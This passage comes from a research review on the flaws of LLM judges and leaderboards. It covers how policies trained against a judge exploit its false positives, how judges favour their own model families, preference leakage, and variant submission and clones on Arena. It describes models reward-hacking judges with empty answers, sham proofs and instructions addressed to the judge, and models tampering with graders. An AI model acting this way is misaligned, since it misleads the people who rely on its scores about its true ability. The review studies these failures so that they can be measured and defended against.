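The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the model rarely used the trigger word at first. Egashira and colleagues found in another comparison that a checker with a higher error rate only held training back, while one with fewer but lopsided errors ruined it.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues asked whether an operator could predict which flaw a model will exploit first. Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the model writes it and the judge rewards it. So for each type of bad answer, or pattern, they multiplied the model's propensity (the share of its answers that show the pattern before training) by the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. The product is the pattern's exposure. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the number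 of undeserved rewards the pattern should earn per step at the start of training.

In one run, for example, the model appealed to its own expertise instead of solving the problem in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted 61% of these appeals. The model offered sham proofs in only 0.59% of its answers, but the judge accepted 90% of them. With 256 answers per step, the appeals should earn 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 rewards and the sham proofs 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4. The model exploited the appeals to expertise first, although someone testing the judge alone would have considered the sham proofs the greater danger.

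To test the idea more widely, the researchers measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 patterns, including single symbols, gibberish, instructions addressed to the judge and bare claims of correctness. The model to be trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote these by itself, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, a quarter of which they had replaced with the patterns. They made three versions of the model. In each version, a given pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated so that every pattern appeared once at each share.

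Next they sampled thousands of answers from each version to measure the propensities, and recorded every exposure score. They then trained the model for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as its sole reward. A rule-based checker identified the wrong answers, but the model never received its results. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of evaluation answers that were wrong, showed the pattern and were still accepted by the judge had risen by five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

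The main experiment had 36 runs, including three controls without planted patterns. The model exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither of these two factors.

These 12 runs share only three starting models, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent trials. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs, each with its own starting model and only two planted patterns. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and either the false-positive rate or the propensity predicted the other. Exposure gave the correct prediction in all six runs.

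The false-positive rate still helps identify which patterns are dangerous at all. Across the 24 core runs, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one about 97% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate about 94% of the time. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict whether the model would exploit it. The judge R1-Distill-Verifier graded 97.9% of them correctly, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The judge it was fine-tuned from graded 93.3% correctly, and the model exploited it in one of three runs.

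Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. A pattern first had to receive a few hundred undeserved rewards, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. The researchers' fitted curve puts the start near step 138 for an exposure of two rewards per step and near step 67 for an exposure of four. Something similar may explain why hacking started much later in some runs than in others in the experiment with planted rubric biases by Wang, Hao and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi note that the biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. The bonus was the same size for every bias, so its size can't explain the difference, but a model attempting the task will more often happen to produce features related to that task.

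A pattern's early lead does not always last. In six runs, three of them with only two planted patterns, the model later exploited a second pattern that the judge accepted more often than the first. Once most of the model's answers use one pattern, an answer that uses it no longer scores higher than the others, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still gain. Initial exposure therefore predicts which pattern the model exploits first, while the false-positive rate matters more for which pattern it exploits by the end of a long training run.

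### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

The researchers trained the model on two sets of problems. Before training, it solved 17% of the hard set and 76% of the easy set. Exploitation occurred only on the hard set, even though some patterns had high exposure on the easy set.

The reason lies in how the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns rewards into learning. For each problem, the model writes a group of eight answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The number that comes out, called the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces the answer. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

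√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

When a trick is the only accepted answer among the eight, q is 1/8 and the trick's advantage is 2.5. If the judge also accepts five honest answers, q is 6/8 and the trick's advantage is only 0.5. If the judge accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. In the experiment, an accepted trick had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation explains only part of this difference, because subtracting the mean alone would still give a ratio of about two.

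Whether training encourages a trick also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems, so a trick that works 60% of the time does far better than an honest attempt. On easy problems they accepted almost two-thirds, so the same trick does slightly worse than an honest attempt and training discourages it on average. A version of the exposure score that accounts for this comparison separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than plain exposure did.

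The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, which may partly explain the result. But Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in work by Wu and Tang. The models in that work could tamper with the program that graded them, and did so most readily when rewards were hard to earn honestly. If the same holds for developers who train against a shared judge, exploits should appear first on the kinds of queries their models handle badly.

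### What happened after a patch

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the runs with a rule that blocked one pattern, much as an operator might patch a known flaw. In two of them, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. This did not change which pattern the model exploited first, because it had exploited a different one first in the original runs.

The other two runs blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first in the original run. The model switched to another pattern, and the patch delayed the start of exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, barely more often than it accepted the model's average answer, so the model had little to gain from using it. Four runs is a small sample, and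 with 14 planted patterns the model always had another one to exploit. A judge with only one serious flaw, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, might benefit much more from a patch.

### Planted and natural flaws

Because the patterns were planted, the experiment provides limited evidence about real training. Before the fine-tuning, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers showed any of the 14 patterns. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every answer would have given fewer than 0.03 undeserved rewards per step, whereas no pattern in the main runs took off with an exposure below 1.92. As expected, the three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The model was also very small, and a larger one might find other patterns. Every task was a math problem with a whole-number answer, and the researchers could detect only the patterns they already knew.

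Models sometimes exploit judges without any planting. The accident that led Zhao and colleagues to their discovery is one case. Gupta and Joshi report another, in which Li, Wu and Liu trained the same model against the same judge ten times on math problems. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and the collapse typically began within about 170 steps. A model can easily produce an empty answer by chance, which fits the exposure account, although nobody recorded a prediction in advance.

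Planting can also happen by accident when a developer trains on another model's output. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which 1.2% of the examples in this kind of training data contained reward hacking. Two of the six models trained on the data began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

Most of the exploits in these experiments would be useless to a commercial developer, because customers would quickly notice a model that answers with punctuation. Such a developer is more likely to keep an exploit that does limited visible damage, like the polite opening in the arithmetic experiment or the answers that only came close to meeting a medical rubric. Exposure should apply to these habits too, and they probably start with a much higher propensity than gibberish does, but no experiment has tested this yet.

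### Forty developers and one flaw

Suppose 40 developers search independently, and each has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

Exposure helps explain how the exploit can then spread to the others. A developer who trains on a successful rival's answers raises its own model's propensity for whatever habits those answers contain, and exposure rises in proportion. In the core runs, the planted doses showed a trend in this direction, just short of statistical significance. The model had 112 chances to exploit a pattern at each dose, and took none at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%.

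Real searches overlap, however. To see what this changes, suppose that the 40 developers fall into groups, and that the members of a group either all find the flaw or all miss it:

| Structure of the 40 developers | Chance that anyone finds the flaw | Average number of finders when someone does |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 87% | 2.3 |
| 10 groups of 4 | 40% | 5 |
| 5 groups of 8 | 23% | 9 |
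| One group of 40 | 5% | 40 |

In every row, each developer has a 5% chance of finding the flaw, so two developers find it on average. Correlation makes it less likely that anyone will find a given flaw, but when someone does, more developers have it at once and fewer need to copy it.

Shared starting models are a likely source of correlation, because models with the same origin tend to behave similarly. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, though commercial developers may use a wider range of models than researchers do. The choice of starting model does seem to matter. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, both models that learned to hack were Qwen models, while a Llama model of similar size hacked little or not at all after the same preparation.

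Even so, the bottom row of the table is unrealistic. The ten runs by Li, Wu and Liu differed only in their random seed, yet just half of them collapsed. Developers with identical methods would therefore still get partly separate chances to find a flaw. A judge also usually has more than one flaw. If it had 20 unrelated flaws, each with a 5% chance of being found, even 40 developers who always found the same flaws would have a 64% chance of finding at least one.

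## Judges that favor their own and related models

A judge that overrates answers from its own model or related models helps some developers from the start and disadvantages the rest. By contrast, any developer can benefit from a judge that accepts empty answers, once the developer's model happens to produce one. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers above equally good answers from other models. Family preference is the same tendency toward models of the same maker or lineage. Both are part of b in the equation J = q + b.

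### Telling bias from merit

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known correct answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified. Judges still chose their own wrong answers, particularly on problems they were bad at solving.

A reference score helps to separate bias from merit. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, take the share of comparisons that a judge awards to its own answers and subtract the share that a reference panel awards to the same answers. Four invented judges show why the subtraction matters:

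| Judge | Own answers' win rate, by the judge | Own answers' win rate, by the reference | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| B | 70% | 55% | +15 points |
| C | 40% | 28% | +12 points |
| D | 60% | 66% | −6 points |

Judges A and B look identical without the reference score. Judge C rules against its own answers in most comparisons, yet it overrates them almost as much as Judge B overrates its own. Judge D usually picks its own answers but still underrates them relative to the reference score.

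Something like D's case occurred in the experiments. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the Llama model, acting as judge, gave Qwen 50.0%. This difference does not clearly show bias in Qwen's judging, because the reference panel of three other models put Qwen even higher, at 54.5%. The panel agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 sampled comparisons, so a gap of two points means little.

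Even with a reference score, random guessing can also be mistaken for self-preference. If a weak model's answers deserve to win 10% of comparisons and the model judges by guessing, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time. The formula will then give 40 points of self-preference, even though authorship had no effect. Chen and colleagues measured 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 14 billion, and concluded that larger judges are less biased.

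Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges that appear to favor their own answers are only guessing. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and measured how often the judge chose it anyway. They then replaced that answer with a similarly inferior one from another model, measured again, and counted only the excess in the first rate as self-preference. On the data that Chen and colleagues had released, the smallest Qwen judge chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, and other models' inferior answers just as often. The 32-billion-parameter version chose its own only 22.3% of the time, but this was 11.9 percentage points more often than it chose other models'. By this measure, self-preference was absent in Qwen models of up to 3 billion parameters and grew with size above that.

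In reproductions of four earlier studies, using 16 models, judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance after correcting for this uncertainty. The correction can remove too much. If the replacement answer came from a model related to the judge, the correction would remove the judge's preference for related models along with the effect of its guessing.

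### Recent measurements

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested for bias using pairs of answers that two reference judges had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Each of 20 models judged pairs that included one of its own answers, in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times. The researchers took the rate at which a model chose its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it chose a designated answer when neither was its own.

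LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models significantly favored their own answers and nine significantly disfavored them. Both LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the better of two clearly unequal answers about 85% of the time, so poor judging does not explain these two extremes.

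The baseline corrects for a judge's sensitivity to order but not for its general preferences. It counts each outside pair from both sides, so a preference for long answers does not change it. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them will therefore show self-preference, even if it would rate a rival's long answer just as highly. The judge's developer gains whether the judge favors its own answers specifically or long answers in general, but the cause affects which correction will work.

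The most recent figures come from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 medical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven, so the quality of the answer cancels out.

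Each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.32. The average is slightly inflated because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes others down. If every judge moved its own answer up by the same amount, 1.07 places would produce the measured 1.22.

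Simpler measures would have misled an operator about how much judges favor their own answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall, and its lift was a below-average 0.97. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 0-to-5 scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a judge scores every answer strictly. Ansari and colleagues have not completed their physician review, so the rankings show that judges place their own answers higher than other judges do, but not which judges are right.

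For family preference, the clearest design is that of Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from the same four families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. No judge scored its own answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that each family won, with ties counted as half:

| Family of the answers | Judged by its own family | Judged by the other three, on average |
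|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family did better under its own judge than under the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and 6.7 on average. A more obvious measure, how much a judge favors its own family over other families, gives 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, mostly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

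Unreliable judging may explain part of the result. The judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and Awuni and colleagues counted these pairs as ties, which pull every win rate toward 50%. An inconsistent Yi judge would therefore give Yi's weak answers a higher win rate than a consistent judge would. However, ties cannot raise Gemma's win rate from 46% to 54%, because they cannot move it past 50%. The family effect also did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human preferences on a subset of the comparisons.

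Not every judge favors its own model family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the Gemma and Llama judges gave their own families win rates 3.80 and 2.63 points higher than the other judges did, but the Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.78 points lower.

### Proposed causes

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 study found that models better at identifying their own text also favored it more. The 2026 paper tested a related idea. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, over 30 rounds, and then scored all the selections on a seven-point scale. No judge saw any text that a model had written.

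When selections were unlabeled, Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points above those of others, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points below. These gaps largely reflected the quality of the selections. After the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. They then labeled selections as the judge's own or as another language model's, sometimes falsely. Judges scored selections labeled as their own 0.43 points higher than those labeled as another model's, no matter who had made them. A similar experiment with research proposals found a smaller effect on overall scores.

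A claim about authorship can therefore change a score. But an operator's judge normally receives no such claim, and the judges in the medical study favored their own answers without one. When Ansari and colleagues displayed the models' names, the average lift for a judge's own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A judge may connect a product name with itself less readily than it connects the words "your own".

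Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a different explanation in 2024, which doesn't require a judge to recognize its own writing. They found that judges rate text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge predicts with high probability, more favorably than people do. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity, and so do those of related models. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned roughly twice as much probability per token to answers from their own family. Accounting for this reduced the family effect in their statistical model by 61%. The reduction doesn't prove that low perplexity causes the preference, because a third factor could lead a judge both to predict an answer better and to score it higher.

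Chae and colleagues treat their unlabeled result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because the judges did not favor their own selections even though each model's selections had a recognizable pattern. But every selection came from the same 200 sentences, which removed differences in wording. Perplexity depends mainly on wording, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary answers.

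Style and training data are two likely sources of familiarity. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one common style, which reduced Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference from 18.7 points to 7.2. They also trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations. As judges, these models had self-preference scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained on their own data.

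### Preference leakage

If shared training data creates the preference, a model from an unrelated developer can acquire it too. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title term for cases where a judge favors a model because that model was trained on answers from the judge or a related model.

In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, starting from versions without chat training. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models against one another.

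The leakage score measures how much better a student does under its own teacher than under the rival's teacher. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the rival's teacher does, its average win rate is 50%. Its win rate under its own teacher is 10 points above that average, and 10 is 20% of 50, so the student's score is 20%. The researchers average the scores of the two students in each pair.

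For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6% with Mistral as the base model and 27.9% with Qwen. The score was also high for students of Llama and Gemini, but close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama. A score of zero means only that the two teachers agreed about the students, which would also happen if both overrated the same one.

With Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

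| Relation of teacher to judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the preference can pass through an intermediate model. Its size also depended on the training method. Training a model to imitate the teacher's answers directly produced the 23.6%, while training on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers produced only 5.2%. Leakage rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared.

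Self-recognition cannot easily explain this. The judges did about as well as chance when asked to identify their students' answers. But a small classifier told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher models.

### How a small bias moves traffic

Suppose models X and Y are equally good, and X belongs to the judge's family. An unbiased judge would give each of them half the wins. If the judge has the average family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, X wins 56.7% of comparisons and Y wins 43.3%. An operator who sends each query to the winner of a comparison will then send X 31% more queries than Y.

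The effect is larger if the operator ranks the models first and sends every query to the leader. With 100 comparisons, X ranks above Y about 91% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost always does. Extra comparisons average out noise but not a constant bias, so they make the bias more likely to decide the ranking. To tie with X, Y would have to become good enough to win 56.7% of comparisons under an unbiased judge.

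Y's developer could more easily train on answers from the judge's family. For two equally good students, a leakage score of 23.6% corresponds to a win rate of about 62% when the student's own teacher judges and 38% when the rival's teacher does. If both teachers are equally biased, each gives its own student about 12 points more than a neutral judge would. That is more than X's advantage of 6.7 points, although the two figures come from different models and tests.

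The operator can't simply treat this as cheating, because it may raise q as well as b. Developers have long trained smaller models on the answers of stronger ones to make them better. A developer that improves its model without imitating the judge's family doesn't get the bonus, and it now competes with two rivals that do.

### What the corrections leave in place

Hiding the models' names is the easiest correction. It prevents the label effect that Chae and colleagues found, but the answers still contain traces of the model that wrote them. In the medical study, judges lifted their own models by more than one place on average even though the names were hidden.

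Rewriting the answers targets those traces directly. When Li and colleagues used another model to remove stylistic features, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% between the GPT and Gemini students, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% between the Llama and Gemini students. In a separate test against human labels, paraphrasing did not help. After rewriting, the judge also no longer scores the text the user will read. If clear layout helps make an answer useful, rewriting removes some true quality along with the bias.

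Changing the judge's instructions has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, but more than half of the improvement came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that asking judges for written reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of a benefit once they controlled for guessing.

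Statistical adjustment corrects the judge's scores without changing the answers. The best method that Li and colleagues tried estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and subtracts it. They tested it on human-labeled comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. The adjustment reduced the gap between GPT-4's mistakes in favor of these models and its mistakes against them from 17.8 percentage points to 7.3. To build this test, the researchers had to know which models were trained on GPT-4's output, and an operator often won't know this.

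Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, adjust each judge's ratings toward the consensus of ten judges, which requires no labels. The adjustment depends on how closely each answer resembles the one the judge would have written. Before the adjustment, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterward, the range was 15% below to 4% above, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by most of the judges remains in the consensus. The method also needs more than one judge, since a single judge provides no consensus.

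The strictest remedy is to bar related judges from scoring a model. *CoEval* (2026) allows only judges from other vendors to score a model, so no judge can favor its own vendor's entry. But models then have different judges, and one may score lower just because its judges are stricter. An operator can avoid this by reserving one model family for judging and barring it from competition. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cautions that some bias may persist even then, because different families learn from overlapping text.

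Neither rule covers the data competitors train on, which most do not disclose. An operator could ban every GPT model from a leaderboard with a GPT judge and still admit a Mistral model trained on 30,000 GPT answers.

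## Submitting many variants and keeping the best

Besides exploiting a judge's biases, a developer can benefit from noise by entering many versions of its model and publishing only the best result, which is usually a lucky one. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of single answers. Most of the evidence comes from Arena's human voters, and some of the findings change when a language model is the judge.

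### The luckiest of 27

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,200. Because votes are limited, each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the ratings land within 10 points of the truth. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The highest measured rating will therefore average 1,220, 20 points too high.

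A rival with a single, equally good model would rank below the best variant 27 times out of 28, because each of the 28 entries is equally likely to rank first. A rival whose model is truly 20 points better would only match the best variant's score on average.

Each additional variant adds less to the expected gain. With the same standard error, the expected gain is 6 points for two variants, 15 for ten and 22 for fifty. Collecting four times as many votes per variant would halve all of these figures.

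### The dispute over Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that a few large companies were gaining this kind of advantage on Arena. They combined records of 2 million anonymous comparisons, which Arena calls battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena's operators, then called LMArena, rejected most of the charges.

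The best-known charge concerns private testing, in which developers learned how each unreleased variant scored and could choose which one to release. Singh and colleagues said this happened under an unstated policy that favored a few companies. In battles sampled from January to March 2025, they found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for image understanding. They found none from academic labs.

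The operators replied that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since the start of 2025. They also pointed to rules covering unreleased models, which LMSYS (2024), the group then running Arena, had published a year earlier. They promised that a future version would explicitly allow several variants per developer, so the old rules were evidently unclear on this point. Even with equal access, a university lab with one model would benefit less than a developer with 27 variants to enter.

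The two sides also disagreed about how many points a developer could gain by luck. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 of them, although their summary of the same simulation gives about 100 points from only 10. The operators objected that the original simulation drew ratings from bell curves of arbitrary width. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they called the real effect an order of magnitude smaller, and in their reply they estimated it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

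The best-of-n formula mostly supports the operators on this point. The best of 50 draws is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. With 1,000 votes instead of 3,000, the standard error would be about 8.5, and the best of 27 variants would gain about 17 points. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, their ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Sampling error is rarely that large on Arena, so most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants.

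Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The operators replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. They are right, since the intervals imply standard errors of about 11 points, and two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average. But this also confirms the complaint, because ordinary noise was enough to lift a model past four competitors.

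The researchers then entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered releasing. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

### Unequal access to battle data

Each battle also gives developers a real user's prompt to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all battle data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily rate for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Private variants add to the imbalance, and Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it ran three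 variants instead of one.

The operators countered that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, and that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. The two open categories in the revised paper total 38.6%, so little disagreement remains about the totals. The operators confirmed that they show the best models more often to improve users' experience. This explains the imbalance, but the models shown more often still have an advantage.

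Past prompts are useful because users repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on the same number of examples each, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the examples coming from Arena battles. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, which come from Arena users.

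| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. The operators objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment can't show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. The objection is fair, but the use of an LLM judge also makes this experiment the part of the dispute most similar to competition under a shared LLM judge. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from judge bias. Training on users' requests may have taught the model to answer such requests better, which a knowledge test would not detect.

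### Fresh votes and what they remove

The operators' main defense was that selection bias disappears as new users vote on the released model. They first planned to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they introduced a "preliminary" tag for every model tested anonymously before release.

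Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still included that rule in late October 2026. Developers may test several unreleased variants, with no fixed limit. Arena gives each variant an anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws it first, and reports the result privately. After release, the score stays preliminary until "enough fresh votes" have come in. A developer who wants a score published shortly before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to cap parallel tests, for example at three per developer, but the policy does neither.

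New votes remove luck from the score. If Arena scored the released model only on new votes, the expected 20-point error in the best-of-27 example would disappear immediately. If it pooled old and new votes, the expected error would fall to 10 points with as many new votes as old, and to 2 points with nine times as many. The policy does not specify which method Arena uses or how many new votes are enough.

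Collecting fresh votes is a weaker defense when the variants differ in traits that voters consistently overrate. Suppose that quality, bias and noise vary independently among the 27 variants, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √300, or 17.3, and the winner scores about 35 points above average, with quality, bias and noise each contributing a third. Fresh votes remove the noise, so the winner's lead over the average falls to about 23 points, half of it bias. Even a million more votes would not remove the bias, because the new voters share the old voters' tastes.

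The operators wrote that any substantial gain must come from improvements to the model. That is true if improvement means pleasing voters more, a definition they seem to accept, since The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Voters' tastes are part of q if an operator wants to measure popularity, but some of them belong in b if it uses the ranking to decide which model answers medical questions.

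One such variant was Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which ranked second on Arena in April 2025, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on Arena, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena had no specific rule against customized ones.

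New votes on the experimental version would not have exposed the problem, since new voters would probably have liked the same style. Users noticed because Meta had released a different model. The written confirmation that Arena now requires addresses this mismatch between the tested and released models. If Meta had released the experimental version, it would have complied with the rule and kept any advantage from that version's style.

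### Why clones pay

Submitting variants can help a developer even without private testing. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study developers who enter identical copies of a model, called clones, in a public ranking. In their formal model, every vote follows the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses, and all voters agree on each model's quality. A developer gains when one of its models comes first in a ranking it cares about, such as the ranking of all models or of open-weight models only.

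A clone has two effects. The first, which Hays and colleagues call the lottery-ticket effect, is that the clone receives its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score. This can only help the developer, and it disappears with unlimited votes because luck then no longer affects the ranking. The second, the new-competitor effect, is that every existing model now also faces the clone, and the results of those matchups shift all the fitted scores slightly. This can help or hurt the developer, but it shrinks as the numbers of models and votes grow.

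Suppose ten developers each enter one model, and all ten models are equally good. Each developer has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters a second copy, its chance rises to 2 in 11, or 18%. With 27 copies, its chance is 27 in 36, or 75%. The paper's main theorem covers less uniform cases. With enough models and enough votes per pair, entering another copy of a model raises the developer's chance of coming first whenever that model has a real chance of coming first and there is also a real chance that none of the developer's models will.

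To estimate the size of the effect, Hays and colleagues took Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the true qualities and simulated new votes. In the rankings for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes, a single clone raised some models by around eight places on average. The gains were much smaller in the general text ranking, which has more votes per pair. Models in crowded parts of a ranking gained most, because a few points can move them past many others. Models are close even near the top of the ranking, where the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of comparisons in early 2026.

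Arena now shows a range of plausible ranks beside each model's exact position, so readers can see when two entries are too close to separate. But it still sorts the list by exact position, and a router that sends every query to the top entry would not use the range.

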